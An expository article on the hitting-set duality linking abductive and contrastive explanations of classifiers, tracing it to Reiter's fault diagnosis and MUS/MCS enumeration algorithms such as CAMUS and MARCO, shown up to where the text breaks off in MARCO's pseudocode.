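# Hitting-set duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, and how it is used to list them all

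## The two kinds of explanation and why each determines the other

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a finite number of classes. A bank's scoring model, for example, takes the facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". Decision trees, random forests and neural networks can all serve as classifiers. People affected by the output often want a reason for it, and researchers in explainable AI have developed many ways to provide one. The most popular tools, including LIME and SHAP, score each feature by its apparent importance without looking inside the classifier. These scores come without guarantees. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions a loan case in which the same explanation fitted both an approved application and a declined one.

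Formal explainability represents the classifier itself as a set of logical statements, so that a solver can prove a proposed explanation right or wrong. It has two basic kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation (AXp) answers "Why this class?" with a minimal set of features whose values guarantee that class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "Why not some other class?" with a minimal set of features whose change can produce another class. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for any single decision, the full list of one kind determines the full list of the other. Minimal hitting sets link the two lists. Researchers had earlier used them to connect minimal groups of contradictory constraints (MUSes) with minimal groups whose removal restores consistency (MCSes).

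### Definitions, with a loan as the example

The set of features is $\mathcal{F} = \{1, \dots, m\}$. Each feature has a domain of possible values, which may be yes or no, a few categories, or the real numbers. A point $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ assigns a value to every feature, and the feature space $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all such points. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the classes. An instance is a pair $(\mathbf{v}, c)$ of a specific point $\mathbf{v}$ and its class $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$.

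Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and low debt, or has a guarantor and collateral. Call steady income feature 1, low debt feature 2, guarantor feature 3 and collateral feature 4, each with value 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Then

$$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \text{approve} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4).$$

There are sixteen possible applicants, and the bank approves seven of them. The applicant in question has all four things, so $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,1,1)$ and $c$ is "approve".

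A set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is a weak AXp if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the class, whatever the other features do:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

The set {1,2} is a weak AXp because four of the sixteen applicants have a steady income and low debt, and the bank approves all four. The set {1,2,3} is also a weak AXp, but the guarantor is unnecessary. An AXp is a subset-minimal weak AXp, meaning that no proper subset of it is a weak AXp. The set {1,2} is an AXp because neither a steady income nor low debt guarantees approval on its own. By the same reasoning, {3,4} is an AXp, and there are no others. Some authors call an AXp a sufficient reason or a PI-explanation (for "prime implicant").

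A set $\mathcal{Y}$ is a weak CXp if freeing those features, while every other feature keeps its value, makes some other class possible:

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin \mathcal{Y}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c.$$

A CXp is a subset-minimal weak CXp. If features 1 and 3 are free, they can change to give the point (0,1,0,1), an applicant with low debt and collateral but neither a steady income nor a guarantor. The bank refuses that applicant, so {1,3} is a weak CXp. If only feature 1 is free, the guarantor and collateral are still enough for approval, and if only feature 3 is free, the steady income and low debt are. {1,3} is therefore a CXp. So are {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, each of which also contains one feature from each route to approval.

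With four features, we can test every subset, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) does for a small regression tree. The result for the loan is as follows.

| Sets of features | Weak AXp? | Weak CXp? |
|---|---|---|
| the empty set | no | no |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | no | no |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | yes, and minimal | no |
| {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | no | yes, and minimal |
| all four sets of three features | yes, not minimal | yes, not minimal |
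| {1,2,3,4} | yes, not minimal | yes, not minimal |

Explanations are specific to an instance, not to the classifier as a whole. Without the guarantor, the applicant is (1,1,0,1) and the bank still approves, but now the only AXp is {1,2} and the CXps are {1} and {2}. Without the steady income as well, the bank refuses. The only AXp for the refusal is {1,3}, the missing income and the missing guarantor. The CXps are {1} and {3}, because getting either one would have been enough for approval. Unsuccessful applicants usually want to know what change would have been enough, and the CXps answer that question.

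### Hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is a minimal hitting set (MHS) if removing any of its elements would stop it from being a hitting set. The AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and the CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

The applicant with all four features illustrates the duality. The set {1,2} hits all four CXps, and it is minimal because only feature 1 hits {1,3} and {1,4}, and only feature 2 hits {2,3} and {2,4}. The set {3,4} is also a minimal hitting set. There are no others, because a hitting set without feature 1 must contain both 3 and 4 to hit {1,3} and {1,4}, and one without feature 2 must contain both to hit {2,3} and {2,4}. Every hitting set therefore contains {1,2} or {3,4}. In the other direction, a minimal hitting set of {1,2} and {3,4} takes one feature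 from each, and the four ways to do this give the four CXps.

Although each list determines the other, one can be so much longer that writing out both may be impractical. If the bank had 20 separate routes to approval, each with its own two conditions, an applicant who met all 40 would have 20 AXps and $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, CXps.

### The proof

Two facts about weak explanations are enough. The first is that both properties are upward closed, meaning that adding features to a weak AXp gives another weak AXp, and likewise for a weak CXp. Fixing more features narrows the set of points on which the class has to be $c$, so the guarantee still holds. Freeing more features widens the set of points that may have a different class, so any point that had a different class before is still included.

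The other fact is that a set $\mathcal{Y}$ is a weak CXp exactly when its complement $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{Y}$ is not a weak AXp. By definition, $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{Y}$ is a weak AXp if every point that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ outside $\mathcal{Y}$ has class $c$. The negation is that some such point has a class other than $c$, which is the definition of $\mathcal{Y}$ being a weak CXp. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, state this equivalence as a separate proposition and use it to prove the duality. In the loan example, seven of the sixteen subsets are weak AXps, and the complements of the other nine are the weak CXps.

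Now the main step: *a set $\mathcal{X}$ is a weak AXp exactly when it hits every weak CXp.*

Suppose that $\mathcal{X}$ is a weak AXp that is disjoint from some weak CXp $\mathcal{Y}$. Then $\mathcal{X}$ is contained in $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{Y}$, so $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{Y}$ is also a weak AXp by upward closure. By the fact about complements, $\mathcal{Y}$ is then not a weak CXp, which is a contradiction.

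Suppose instead that $\mathcal{X}$ is not a weak AXp. By the fact about complements, $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{X}$ is a weak CXp. But $\mathcal{X}$ shares no element with its complement, so it does not hit this weak CXp.

Every weak CXp contains a CXp, because there are finitely many features and we can keep removing them until no further removal is possible. A set that hits all the CXps therefore hits all the weak CXps, and the converse holds because each CXp is itself a weak CXp. So the weak AXps are exactly the hitting sets of the CXps. Taking the minimal sets on both sides shows that the AXps are exactly the MHSes of the CXps, which proves half of the theorem.

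For the other half, exchange the words "AXp" and "CXp" throughout. The fact about complements reads the same in both directions, and both properties are upward closed, so every line of the argument survives the exchange. $\blacksquare$

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works internally. The classifier could be a decision tree, a neural network or a table of inputs and outputs, and the feature domains could be infinite, as long as the number of features is finite. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same proof for inputs with missing values. It shows that a set that hits every CXp is a weak AXp and that a set that hits every AXp is a weak CXp, and the duality then follows from minimality.

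Upward closure also makes minimality easier to check. A weak AXp with $k$ features is minimal if none of its $2^k - 1$ proper subsets is a weak AXp. If any of them were, upward closure implies that some subset with just one feature removed would be too, so testing the $k$ single removals is enough. For a set of 20 features, this takes 20 tests instead of 1,048,575.

#### Why "exactly" matters

Papers often state the theorem as "each AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps and vice versa". Read literally, this is weaker than what the proof establishes. Suppose someone explaining the loan has found only the CXps {1,3} and {2,4}. Both are minimal hitting sets of the AXps {1,2} and {3,4}, and each of those AXps is a minimal hitting set of the two CXps, so the literal reading holds even though two CXps are missing. But {1,4} is also a minimal hitting set of {1,3} and {2,4}, and it is not an AXp,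 because a steady income and collateral do not guarantee the decision. A minimal hitting set of an incomplete list is therefore only a candidate explanation.

The stronger form, which Marques-Silva states in the 2022 survey with an "if and only if", also gives a way to tell when a list is complete. If every minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far is an AXp, then there are no other AXps. This is because any AXp hits all the CXps found, so it contains one of their minimal hitting sets. That hitting set is itself an AXp, and by minimality the two are equal. The survey applies the duality to a short list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin. An animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, one with many teeth is; otherwise, one of length 4 is not; and any other animal is. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5, the answer is "dolphin". Inspection gives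 the AXp {gills, length} and the CXps {gills} and {length}. Each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so both lists are complete.

#### Classifiers that never change their answer

If the bank approved everybody, the empty set would be a weak AXp, and hence the only AXp. No change could lead to a refusal, so there would be no CXps. The theorem still holds in this case if we apply the definition of a hitting set literally. Every set hits all the CXps because there are none to hit, so the only minimal hitting set is the empty set, which is the AXp. The AXps have no hitting set, since no set can share an element with the empty set, and this matches the absence of CXps.

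Most papers rule this case out by assumption. Izza and colleagues, for example, require that the empty set not be a weak AXp and that the full set of features be a weak CXp. The theorem holds without this restriction, but some algorithms rely on it. A procedure that frees all the features and then works down to a CXp must begin from a point with a different class, and a constant classifier has no such point.

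### Two misreadings of a contrastive explanation

The CXp {1,3} means that some change to the income and guarantor features leads to a refusal, but not every change does. Freeing features 1 and 3 gives four combinations of values, and the bank refuses the loan only when both the income and the guarantor are lost. Changing just one of them leaves the loan approved. This is consistent with the definition, which requires only that there exists a combination that changes the decision. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* words the condition as letting the features take "some arbitrary value", where "some" must not be read as "any". The 2021 paper also describes a CXp through the features outside it, which form a maximal set that one can hold fixed while a different class remains possible.

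Changing only the features in a CXp flips the prediction only if all of them change, because otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. If the features are binary, the only possible flip is to reverse them all. If they can take more than two values, there are several ways to change them all, and some may not flip the prediction. In the dolphin example, {length} is a CXp, and changing the length from 5 to 4 changes the answer to "not a dolphin", but changing it from 5 to 3 does not.

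Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, make this distinction between enabling a change and guaranteeing one, and define a further kind of explanation that guarantees the change. It lists the features to change, their new values, and a supporting set of features that must stay as they are; all other features may vary. For the loan, setting income and guarantor to 0 needs no supporting features, because the bank then refuses whatever the values of debt and collateral. The minimal sets of features to change are the same as the CXps, and the definition adds their new values and the supporting set.

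A CXp is minimal by inclusion, meaning that no feature can be removed from it if changing the remaining ones must still be able to change the decision. The other misreading takes "minimal" to mean "closest", but the definition uses no measure of distance. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income plus savings is at least 100 thousand, and refuses one with 98 thousand. In straight-line distance, the nearest approved point adds one thousand to each, a move of about 1.4 thousand. But {income, savings} is not a CXp, because adding two thousand to income alone would be enough. The CXps are {income} and {savings}, though each requires a longer move of 2 thousand.

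A CXp also does not have to contain as few features as possible. Béjar and colleagues apply a decision tree for diagnosing dengue fever to a patient whose neutrophil count and temperature are unknown and may take any value. The tree predicts that dengue is likely or very likely. The AXps are {platelet count, white cell count} and {hematocrit, platelet count}, and the CXps are {platelet count} and {hematocrit, white cell count}. The second CXp counts even though it has twice as many features as the first. If it were discarded for being larger, the duality would no longer recover the AXps, because the only minimal hitting set of the remaining CXp is {platelet count}, which does not guarantee the prediction.

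Explanations based on distance are an alternative with roots in philosophy, where Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis analysed "if A had been the case, B would have been" by looking at the closest possible worlds in which A holds. They also take much more computation. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, on 3,755 predictions of tree-based models, finding one CXp took 0.78 seconds on average and always finished. Listing all the closest points with a different class, with distance measured as the number of features changed, reached the five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the cases that finished, there were up to 17,697 such points.

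### What the duality reveals about a single feature

Some questions about individual features are easier to answer from one list than from the other. For example, a feature appears in every AXp exactly when it forms a CXp on its own. If {*i*} is a CXp, then every AXp must hit it, and so must contain *i*. Conversely, if *i* is in every AXp, then {*i*} hits them all. It is a minimal hitting set because the empty set hits nothing and there is always at least one AXp, since the full set of features is a weak AXp for any instance. So {*i*} is a CXp.

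Researchers call such a feature necessary. We can test whether a feature is necessary without listing any explanations, by freeing it, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether the class can change. Platelet count passes this test for the dengue patient, and both AXps contain it. The applicant with four good features has no CXp of size one, so no feature is necessary, and the applicant could lose any one of the four and still get the loan. At the opposite extreme, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example where the CXps are {1}, {2} and {3}, so the only AXp is {1,2,3}. Symmetrically, a feature is an AXp by itself exactly when it is in every CXp.

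A weaker question is whether a feature matters to the decision at all, meaning that it lies in at least one AXp. Either kind of explanation can be used to answer this, because a feature lies in some AXp exactly when it lies in some CXp. Suppose an AXp $\mathcal{X}$ contains *i*. Since $\mathcal{X}$ is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, removing *i* from it would leave some CXp $\mathcal{Y}$ unhit. So *i* is the only element that $\mathcal{X}$ shares with $\mathcal{Y}$, and therefore lies in a CXp. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the converse.

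Features that pass are relevant, and the rest are irrelevant to the decision. A classifier can still test a feature that is irrelevant in this sense. One of the dolphin rules tests for teeth, yet teeth occur in no AXp and no CXp for the animal above. Marques-Silva gives a starker example, a decision tree for tic-tac-toe and an input whose path from root to leaf tests five features. Reading the path as an explanation gives a rule with five conditions, but the only AXp is {3,5}, and the CXps are {3} and {5}. The other three features on the path are irrelevant, and changing any or all of them cannot alter the prediction as long as features 3 and 5 keep their values.

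## Fault diagnosis and contradictory formulas, 1987 to 2008

Researchers had used this duality for about three decades before anyone applied it to classifiers. Reiter proved it for faulty devices in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). The task was to work out which components could have failed, given only the device's design and measurements that disagree with it. Medical expert systems of the time, such as MYCIN, instead used rules of thumb from experienced diagnosticians.

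### Conflict sets and diagnoses

Reiter represents the design as a system description, SD, a set of logical sentences about how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect. The observation, OBS, records the measurements. The sentence $\neg \mathrm{AB}(c)$ means that component $c$ is "not abnormal", i.e. that it works. The device has a fault if SD and OBS contradict the assumption that every component works.

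In a circuit of three gates, an AND gate receives the inputs 1 and 1, and its output goes to a NOT gate and to an OR gate whose other input is 0. If all the gates work, the AND gate outputs 1, the NOT gate outputs 0 and the OR gate outputs 1. But a technician measures an output of 1 from the NOT gate and 0 from the OR gate, so both final outputs are wrong.

A conflict set is a set $C$ of components that cannot all be working:

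$$\mathrm{SD} \cup \mathrm{OBS} \cup \{\neg \mathrm{AB}(c) : c \in C\} \ \text{ is inconsistent.}$$

In the circuit, {AND, NOT} is a conflict set, because if both gates worked, the NOT gate would output 0. {AND, OR} is another, because if both worked, the OR gate would output 1. {NOT, OR} is not a conflict set, because both gates could be working if the AND gate were faulty and had output 0.

A diagnosis is a minimal set $\Delta$ of components such that all the others could be working:

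$$\mathrm{SD} \cup \mathrm{OBS} \cup \{\neg \mathrm{AB}(c) : c \notin \Delta\} \ \text{ is consistent.}$$

The circuit has two diagnoses, {AND} and {NOT, OR}. The AND and NOT gates may both have failed, but {AND, NOT} is not a diagnosis, because a faulty AND gate alone is enough to explain the measurements.

Reiter's theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Using only the minimal conflict sets, which here are {AND, NOT} and {AND, OR}, gives the same diagnoses. The proof in the previous section also works here if we replace AXps with minimal conflict sets and CXps with diagnoses. This is because adding components to a conflict set gives another conflict set, and the components outside $\Delta$ can all be working exactly when they do not form a conflict set. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams independently proposed the same characterization, though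 Reiter notes that they worked without formal definitions.

Correct measurements can produce conflicts too. One of Reiter's examples has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should compute 3 × 2. An adder A1 sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and an adder A2 sums those of M2 and M3. Both sums should be 12, but A1 gives 10 while A2 gives 12. One minimal conflict set is {M1, M2, A1}, the components that lead to the wrong sum. The other is {M1, M3, A1, A2}, because M2 must have output 4 if M1 and A1 work, but 6 if M3 and A2 work. The minimal hitting sets are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. A fault in M2 alone could explain the wrong sum from A1, but the correct sum from A2 rules it out.

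### The hitting-set tree

Reiter's method finds conflict sets only as it needs them, while building a tree of possible diagnoses. Finding all the conflict sets first and then computing their minimal hitting sets would also work, but finding a conflict set takes a computationally intensive call to a theorem prover, and a prover may derive the same conflict in many ways.

Each node of the tree stands for a set $H$ of components presumed faulty, which is empty at the root. The prover checks whether all the other components could be working. If they could, $H$ hits every conflict set. If not, the prover returns a conflict set that shares no component with $H$. Any diagnosis that contains $H$ must include something from this set, so the node gets one branch for each of its members. For the three gates, the tree grows as follows:

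1. At the root, the prover finds that the gates cannot all be working and returns {AND, NOT}. The tree gets a branch for each.
2. At {AND}, the other two gates could be working, so {AND} is a diagnosis.
3. At {NOT}, the other two gates cannot both be working. The prover returns {AND, OR}, which gives two more branches.
4. The set {NOT, AND} contains a known diagnosis, so the algorithm closes this node without calling the prover.
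5. At {NOT, OR}, the AND gate could be working, so {NOT, OR} is a diagnosis.

This takes four calls. Reiter's main example, a five-gate circuit that adds binary digits, has three diagnoses, and the algorithm can find them in five calls. It computes only two conflict sets out of a possible ten. (Reiter gives the total as 12, apparently by counting two of them twice.)

The tree grows one level at a time, so diagnoses with fewer components come first. An engineer who considers three simultaneous failures too unlikely can stop after the second level. The method works with any prover guaranteed to find a conflict set when one exists, and the conflict sets need not be minimal.

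When the prover returns a conflict set that is a proper subset of an earlier one, Reiter's published algorithm cuts the branches for the components that appear only in the earlier set. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that this can lose a diagnosis. Their example is the collection {a,b}, {b,c}, {a,c}, {b,d}, {b}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a,b} and {b,c}. Two paths in the tree lead to {a,b}, one through a and then b, the other through b and then a. The algorithm keeps the first and closes the second as a duplicate. When the prover later returns {b}, a subset of the root's set {a,b}, the algorithm cuts the root's branch for a, which removes the only remaining path to the diagnosis {a,b}.

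Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which both paths lead to the same node. If the algorithm cuts one path, the other still leads to the node. They proved that the revised algorithm finds every minimal hitting set. The problem never arises if the prover returns only minimal conflict sets, because no minimal conflict set is a proper subset of another.

### MUSes and MCSes

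Contradictions also turn up in software requirements, product configurations and computer programs with type errors. In general, there are hard constraints, which must hold, and relaxable constraints, which we could give up. Suppose the hard constraints are consistent by themselves but adding all the relaxable ones makes them inconsistent.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of relaxable constraints that is inconsistent with the hard constraints but becomes consistent with them if any one of its members is removed. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of relaxable constraints whose removal restores consistency, when removing only some of them would not. The constraints left after removing an MCS form a maximal satisfiable subset, meaning that adding back any removed constraint would cause a contradiction.

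In Reiter's setting, the system description and the observation are hard constraints, while the assumptions that individual components work can be relaxed. The minimal conflict sets are then the MUSes, and the diagnoses are the MCSes. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2016) accordingly credits Reiter with the relation between MUSes and MCSes.

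*On Finding All Minimally Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton and Sakallah, 2005) illustrates the relation with a formula of four clauses. We can read the formula as instructions for installing software, where $x$ means "install the editor" and $y$ means "install the library".

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | Install the editor. |
| 2 | $\neg x$ | Do not install the editor. |
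| 3 | $\neg x \vee y$ | The editor needs the library. |
| 4 | $\neg y$ | Do not install the library. |

If all four clauses are relaxable, the MUSes are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The first is a direct contradiction, and in the second the editor needs a library that clause 4 forbids. Dropping clause 1 resolves both, so {1} is an MCS. If clause 1 stays, clause 2 must be dropped along with either clause 3 or clause 4, so the other MCSes are {2,3} and {2,4}. The MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, and vice versa.

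In practice, clause 3 would probably be hard, because the user cannot change what the editor needs. The MUSes would then be {1,2} and {1,4}, the MCSes would be {1} and {2,4}, and the duality would still hold.

Several groups arrived at the relation independently. Birnbaum and Lozinskii proved both directions in 2003, in work on reasoning with inconsistent knowledge, but did not explore it further. Bailey and Stuckey noted it in 2005 while looking for ways to explain type errors in Haskell programs. They described it through the maximal satisfiable subsets, whose complements are the hitting sets of the MUSes. Liffiton and colleagues also published it in 2005, for scheduling problems. *Enumerating Infeasibility*, a later paper on listing MUSes, traces the relation to the diagnosis research of 1987.

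### Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm

Earlier methods for listing all MUSes searched the subsets of the constraints directly. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2018) traces this approach to Hou's work on diagnosis. *Finding All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Garcia de la Banda, Stuckey and Wazny, 2003) made it faster by accounting for which constraints are independent of one another. But $n$ constraints have $2^n$ subsets, so a direct search soon takes too long, even with good rules for skipping some of them.

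Bailey and Stuckey used the duality to decide which subsets to test. Their algorithm, Dualize and Advance, starts with an empty set, called the seed, and tries to add each constraint in turn, keeping those that cause no contradiction. The result is a maximal satisfiable subset, and the constraints left out form an MCS. The algorithm then computes the minimal hitting sets of all the MCSes found so far and tests whether each is satisfiable. An unsatisfiable one is a MUS. If the algorithm finds a satisfiable one, it uses that set as the next seed. When all are unsatisfiable, the list of MUSes is complete.

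Here is a run on the four clauses, all of them relaxable.

| Round | Seed | Maximal satisfiable subset | New MCS | Minimal hitting sets so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | {1,3} | {2,4} | {2}, {4} |
| 2 | {2} | {2,3,4} | {1} | {1,2}, {1,4} |
| 3 | {1,4} | {1,4} | {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3,4} |

In the second round, {1,2} is unsatisfiable, so it is a MUS. The set {1,4} is satisfiable, because we can install the editor without the library if we ignore clause 3, and it becomes the next seed. In the third round, both hitting sets are unsatisfiable, so the algorithm stops.

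If a minimal hitting set of the known MCSes is unsatisfiable, it is a minimal contradiction, even if some MCSes are still missing. Removing any element leaves one of the known MCSes unhit, so the remaining elements lie inside the corresponding maximal satisfiable subset and are satisfiable. Each new seed leads to a new MCS, because the seed contains at least one member of every MCS found before, and growing it keeps those members in.

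### CAMUS

Mark Liffiton and Karem Sakallah separated the two tasks that Bailey and Stuckey had interleaved. Their algorithm, CAMUS (Compute All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets), first lists all the MCSes and then computes their hitting sets. *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* (Liffiton and Sakallah, 2008) gives the full version. In their 2005 comparison on Boolean formulas, their method was 10 to 100 times faster than their own implementation of Dualize and Advance. Bailey later told them that the published version of Dualize and Advance could be improved, but they did not expect the improvement to close the gap.

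#### Listing the MCSes

CAMUS uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For each relaxable clause $c_i$, CAMUS creates a new variable $y_i$ and replaces the clause with $\neg y_i \vee c_i$. Setting $y_i$ to true enforces $c_i$, while setting it to false effectively removes $c_i$, because the new clause is then satisfied whether or not $c_i$ is.

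CAMUS first allows at most one switch to be off. If the solver finds a solution, the clause whose switch is off is an MCS. CAMUS records it and adds a blocking clause that requires at least one switch in that MCS to stay on, which rules out the MCS and every set that contains it. When there are no more solutions with one switch off, CAMUS raises the limit to two, and so on. Each set found this way is minimal, because CAMUS would already have found and blocked any smaller correction set inside it.

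For the four clauses, a limit of one gives the MCS {1} and the blocking clause $y_1$. A limit of two gives {2,3} and {2,4}, with the blocking clauses $y_2 \vee y_3$ and $y_2 \vee y_4$. No solution then remains, even without a limit, because clause 1 must be on, along with either clause 2 or both of clauses 3 and 4, and each option switches on an entire MUS. The list of MCSes is therefore complete.

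While the limit stays the same, the solver can reuse what it has learned, because each blocking clause only narrows the search. Raising the limit allows solutions that the old limit excluded, so the solver has to start a new search, though it keeps all the blocking clauses.

#### From MCSes to MUSes

The second phase needs no solver. It computes all the minimal hitting sets of the now complete list of MCSes, a task called dualization. CAMUS picks a clause and an MCS that contains it, then deletes the other members of that MCS from all the remaining MCSes. The chosen clause is now the only one that can hit that MCS, so it cannot become redundant later. The algorithm then drops every MCS that the clause hits and repeats these steps until no MCS is left.

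If CAMUS picks clause 3 from {2,3}, it deletes clause 2, which reduces {2,4} to {4}. The remaining sets are {1} and {4}, so the result is {1,3,4}. If it picks clause 2 instead, that clause also hits {2,4}, so only {1} remains and the result is {1,2}. Trying every choice gives all the MUSes. Different choices can lead to the same MUS, so CAMUS stores the states it has visited to avoid repeating work.

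#### Why the MCSes come first

A SAT solver can find, in a single search, a set of clauses to drop and values that satisfy all the others. A MUS is a set of clauses that no assignment of values can satisfy together. An ordinary SAT solver cannot search for such a set and check that every assignment fails at the same time, so it can only test one proposed set after another. Satisfiability is in NP, where a positive answer has a short proof that is easy to check. Unsatisfiability is in co-NP, and nobody knows of short proofs for it in general.

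Showing that an MCS is minimal also requires showing that no smaller part of it would have been enough. CAMUS avoids checking this separately for each MCS. When the solver finds no further solution at a given limit, that one result establishes this for every set of that size.

### When there are too many MCSes

Liffiton and Sakallah tested CAMUS on 84 formulas describing which combinations of car options are possible, each with about 4,000 to 8,000 clauses. With ten minutes for each phase, CAMUS listed all the MCSes for 49 of the formulas. The number of MUSes ranged from one to many millions. One formula had 257 MCSes but $2^{127}$ MUSes, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which they calculated from the structure of the MCSes. The second phase produced an average of nearly 26,000 MUSes per second, and it could be stopped at any point with the MUSes found so far still being genuine.

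CAMUS cannot produce any MUSes until its first phase is complete. On the other 35 formulas, it had found an average of 26,000 MCSes when time ran out, but no MUSes. A minimal hitting set of an incomplete list of MCSes may be satisfiable, in which case it is not a MUS. In the software example, if CAMUS had found only {1} and {2,4}, its second phase would have returned {1,4} as well as {1,2}, although {1,4} is not a contradiction. Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm tests each hitting set with a solver, but the second phase of CAMUS relies on having the complete list.

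A formula can have few MUSes but a huge number of MCSes, just as the bank with 20 routes to approval had far more CXps than AXps. Twenty contradictions of three clauses each, with no clauses in common, give 20 MUSes but $3^{20}$ MCSes, about 3.5 billion. At the average pace of the 35 unfinished runs, listing them would take about two and a half years. The search would also find nothing in its first 19 rounds, because every MCS has exactly 20 clauses.

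Sometimes the excess comes from how the problem is written. In hardware verification, one statement about a design can become thousands of clauses. Liffiton and Sakallah gave all the clauses from the same statement a single switch, so that CAMUS would keep or drop them together. With a separate switch for each clause, CAMUS finished the first phase within ten minutes on only 5 of 31 formulas from three processor designs. Grouping the clauses let it finish that phase on all 31, in at most 1.5 seconds each. The largest formula had over 160,000 clauses but only 16 statements, and two MCSes.

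For other cases, they developed a variant that doesn't try to find every MUS. Each time it finds an MCS, it keeps at least one of the clauses and permanently deletes the rest from the formula, so the formula stays contradictory. In effect, the variant lists all the MCSes of a smaller contradictory formula, and any MUS of that formula is also a MUS of the original. When it kept two clauses per MCS where possible, it finished the first phase in under two minutes on each of the 35 difficult car formulas. The number of MUSes it then found ranged from 2 to more than 14 million.

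The variant misses every MUS that contains a deleted clause. It also still has to finish its first phase before it can output anything. In *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration*, Bendík, Beneš and colleagues (2016) identify this delay as the main weakness of CAMUS for anyone who needs only a few MUSes quickly. They report that MARCO, a later algorithm that outputs MUSes as it finds them, was slower than CAMUS when listing every MUS was feasible, but found at least some MUSes in cases where CAMUS often found none.

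## Listing contradictions one at a time, 2013 to 2016

In 2013, two groups independently published nearly the same algorithm to avoid CAMUS's long wait before its first MUS. *Partial MUS Enumeration* (Previti and Marques-Silva, 2013) introduced eMUS, intended for formulas with too many MUSes to list in full. *Enumerating Infeasibility* (Liffiton and Malik, 2013) introduced MARCO, named for "Mapping Regions of Constraint sets" and the explorer Marco Polo. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) merged the two under the name MARCO.

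Liffiton and Malik wanted to find the first MUS at least as quickly as the best existing programs for finding a single MUS, and to find each later one after a similar delay.

### A map of the unexplored subsets

Any set that contains an inconsistent set is also inconsistent, and any subset of a consistent set is consistent, so checking one set can show whether many others are consistent.

MARCO keeps track of the remaining subsets with a logical formula called the map. The map has one variable $p_i$ for each relaxable constraint $i$, and each assignment of true or false to these variables represents the subset of constraints whose variables are true. The solutions of the map are the subsets whose consistency is still unknown. At the start the map has no clauses, so every subset is a solution.

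When MARCO finds a MUS $M$, it adds the clause

$$\bigvee_{i \in M} \neg p_i,$$

which rules out $M$ and every set that contains it. When it finds an MCS $D$, it adds

$$\bigvee_{i \in D} p_i,$$

which rules out every set that has no member in $D$. All those sets are consistent, because they lie inside the maximal satisfiable subset that remains when $D$ is removed.

A solution of the map is a set that hits every known MCS and whose complement hits every known MUS. Each result adds only one clause to the map. By contrast, Bailey and Stuckey's algorithm computes all the minimal hitting sets of the known MCSes in every round, and the number of these hitting sets can be exponential even when there are few MUSes.

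### The algorithm

In each round, MARCO uses a SAT solver to find a solution of the map, called the seed. A second solver tests whether the seed is consistent with the hard constraints. MARCO then shrinks an inconsistent seed to a MUS or grows a consistent one to a maximal satisfiable subset.

```
MARCO(C):                      C = all relaxable constraints
  map = formula with no clauses
  while map has a solution:
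    seed = the constraints whose variables are true in a solution
    if seed is inconsistent:
      M = Shrink(seed)
      output the MUS M
      add to map: at least one member of M is out
    else:
      S = Grow(seed)
      D = C without S
      output the MCS D
      add to map: at least one member of D is in

Shrink(seed):
  for each constraint c in the original seed:
    if seed without c is inconsistent:
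      remove c from seed
  return seed

Grow(seed):
  for each constraint c outside the original seed:
    if seed with c is consistent:
      add c to seed
  return seed
```

Shrink needs only one pass through the constraints. It keeps a constraint $c$ only if removing $c$ would make the seed consistent. Later removals only make the seed smaller, so removing $c$ would still make it consistent, and $c$ remains necessary. Grow also needs only one pass, because a constraint that contradicts the seed still contradicts it after more constraints are added.

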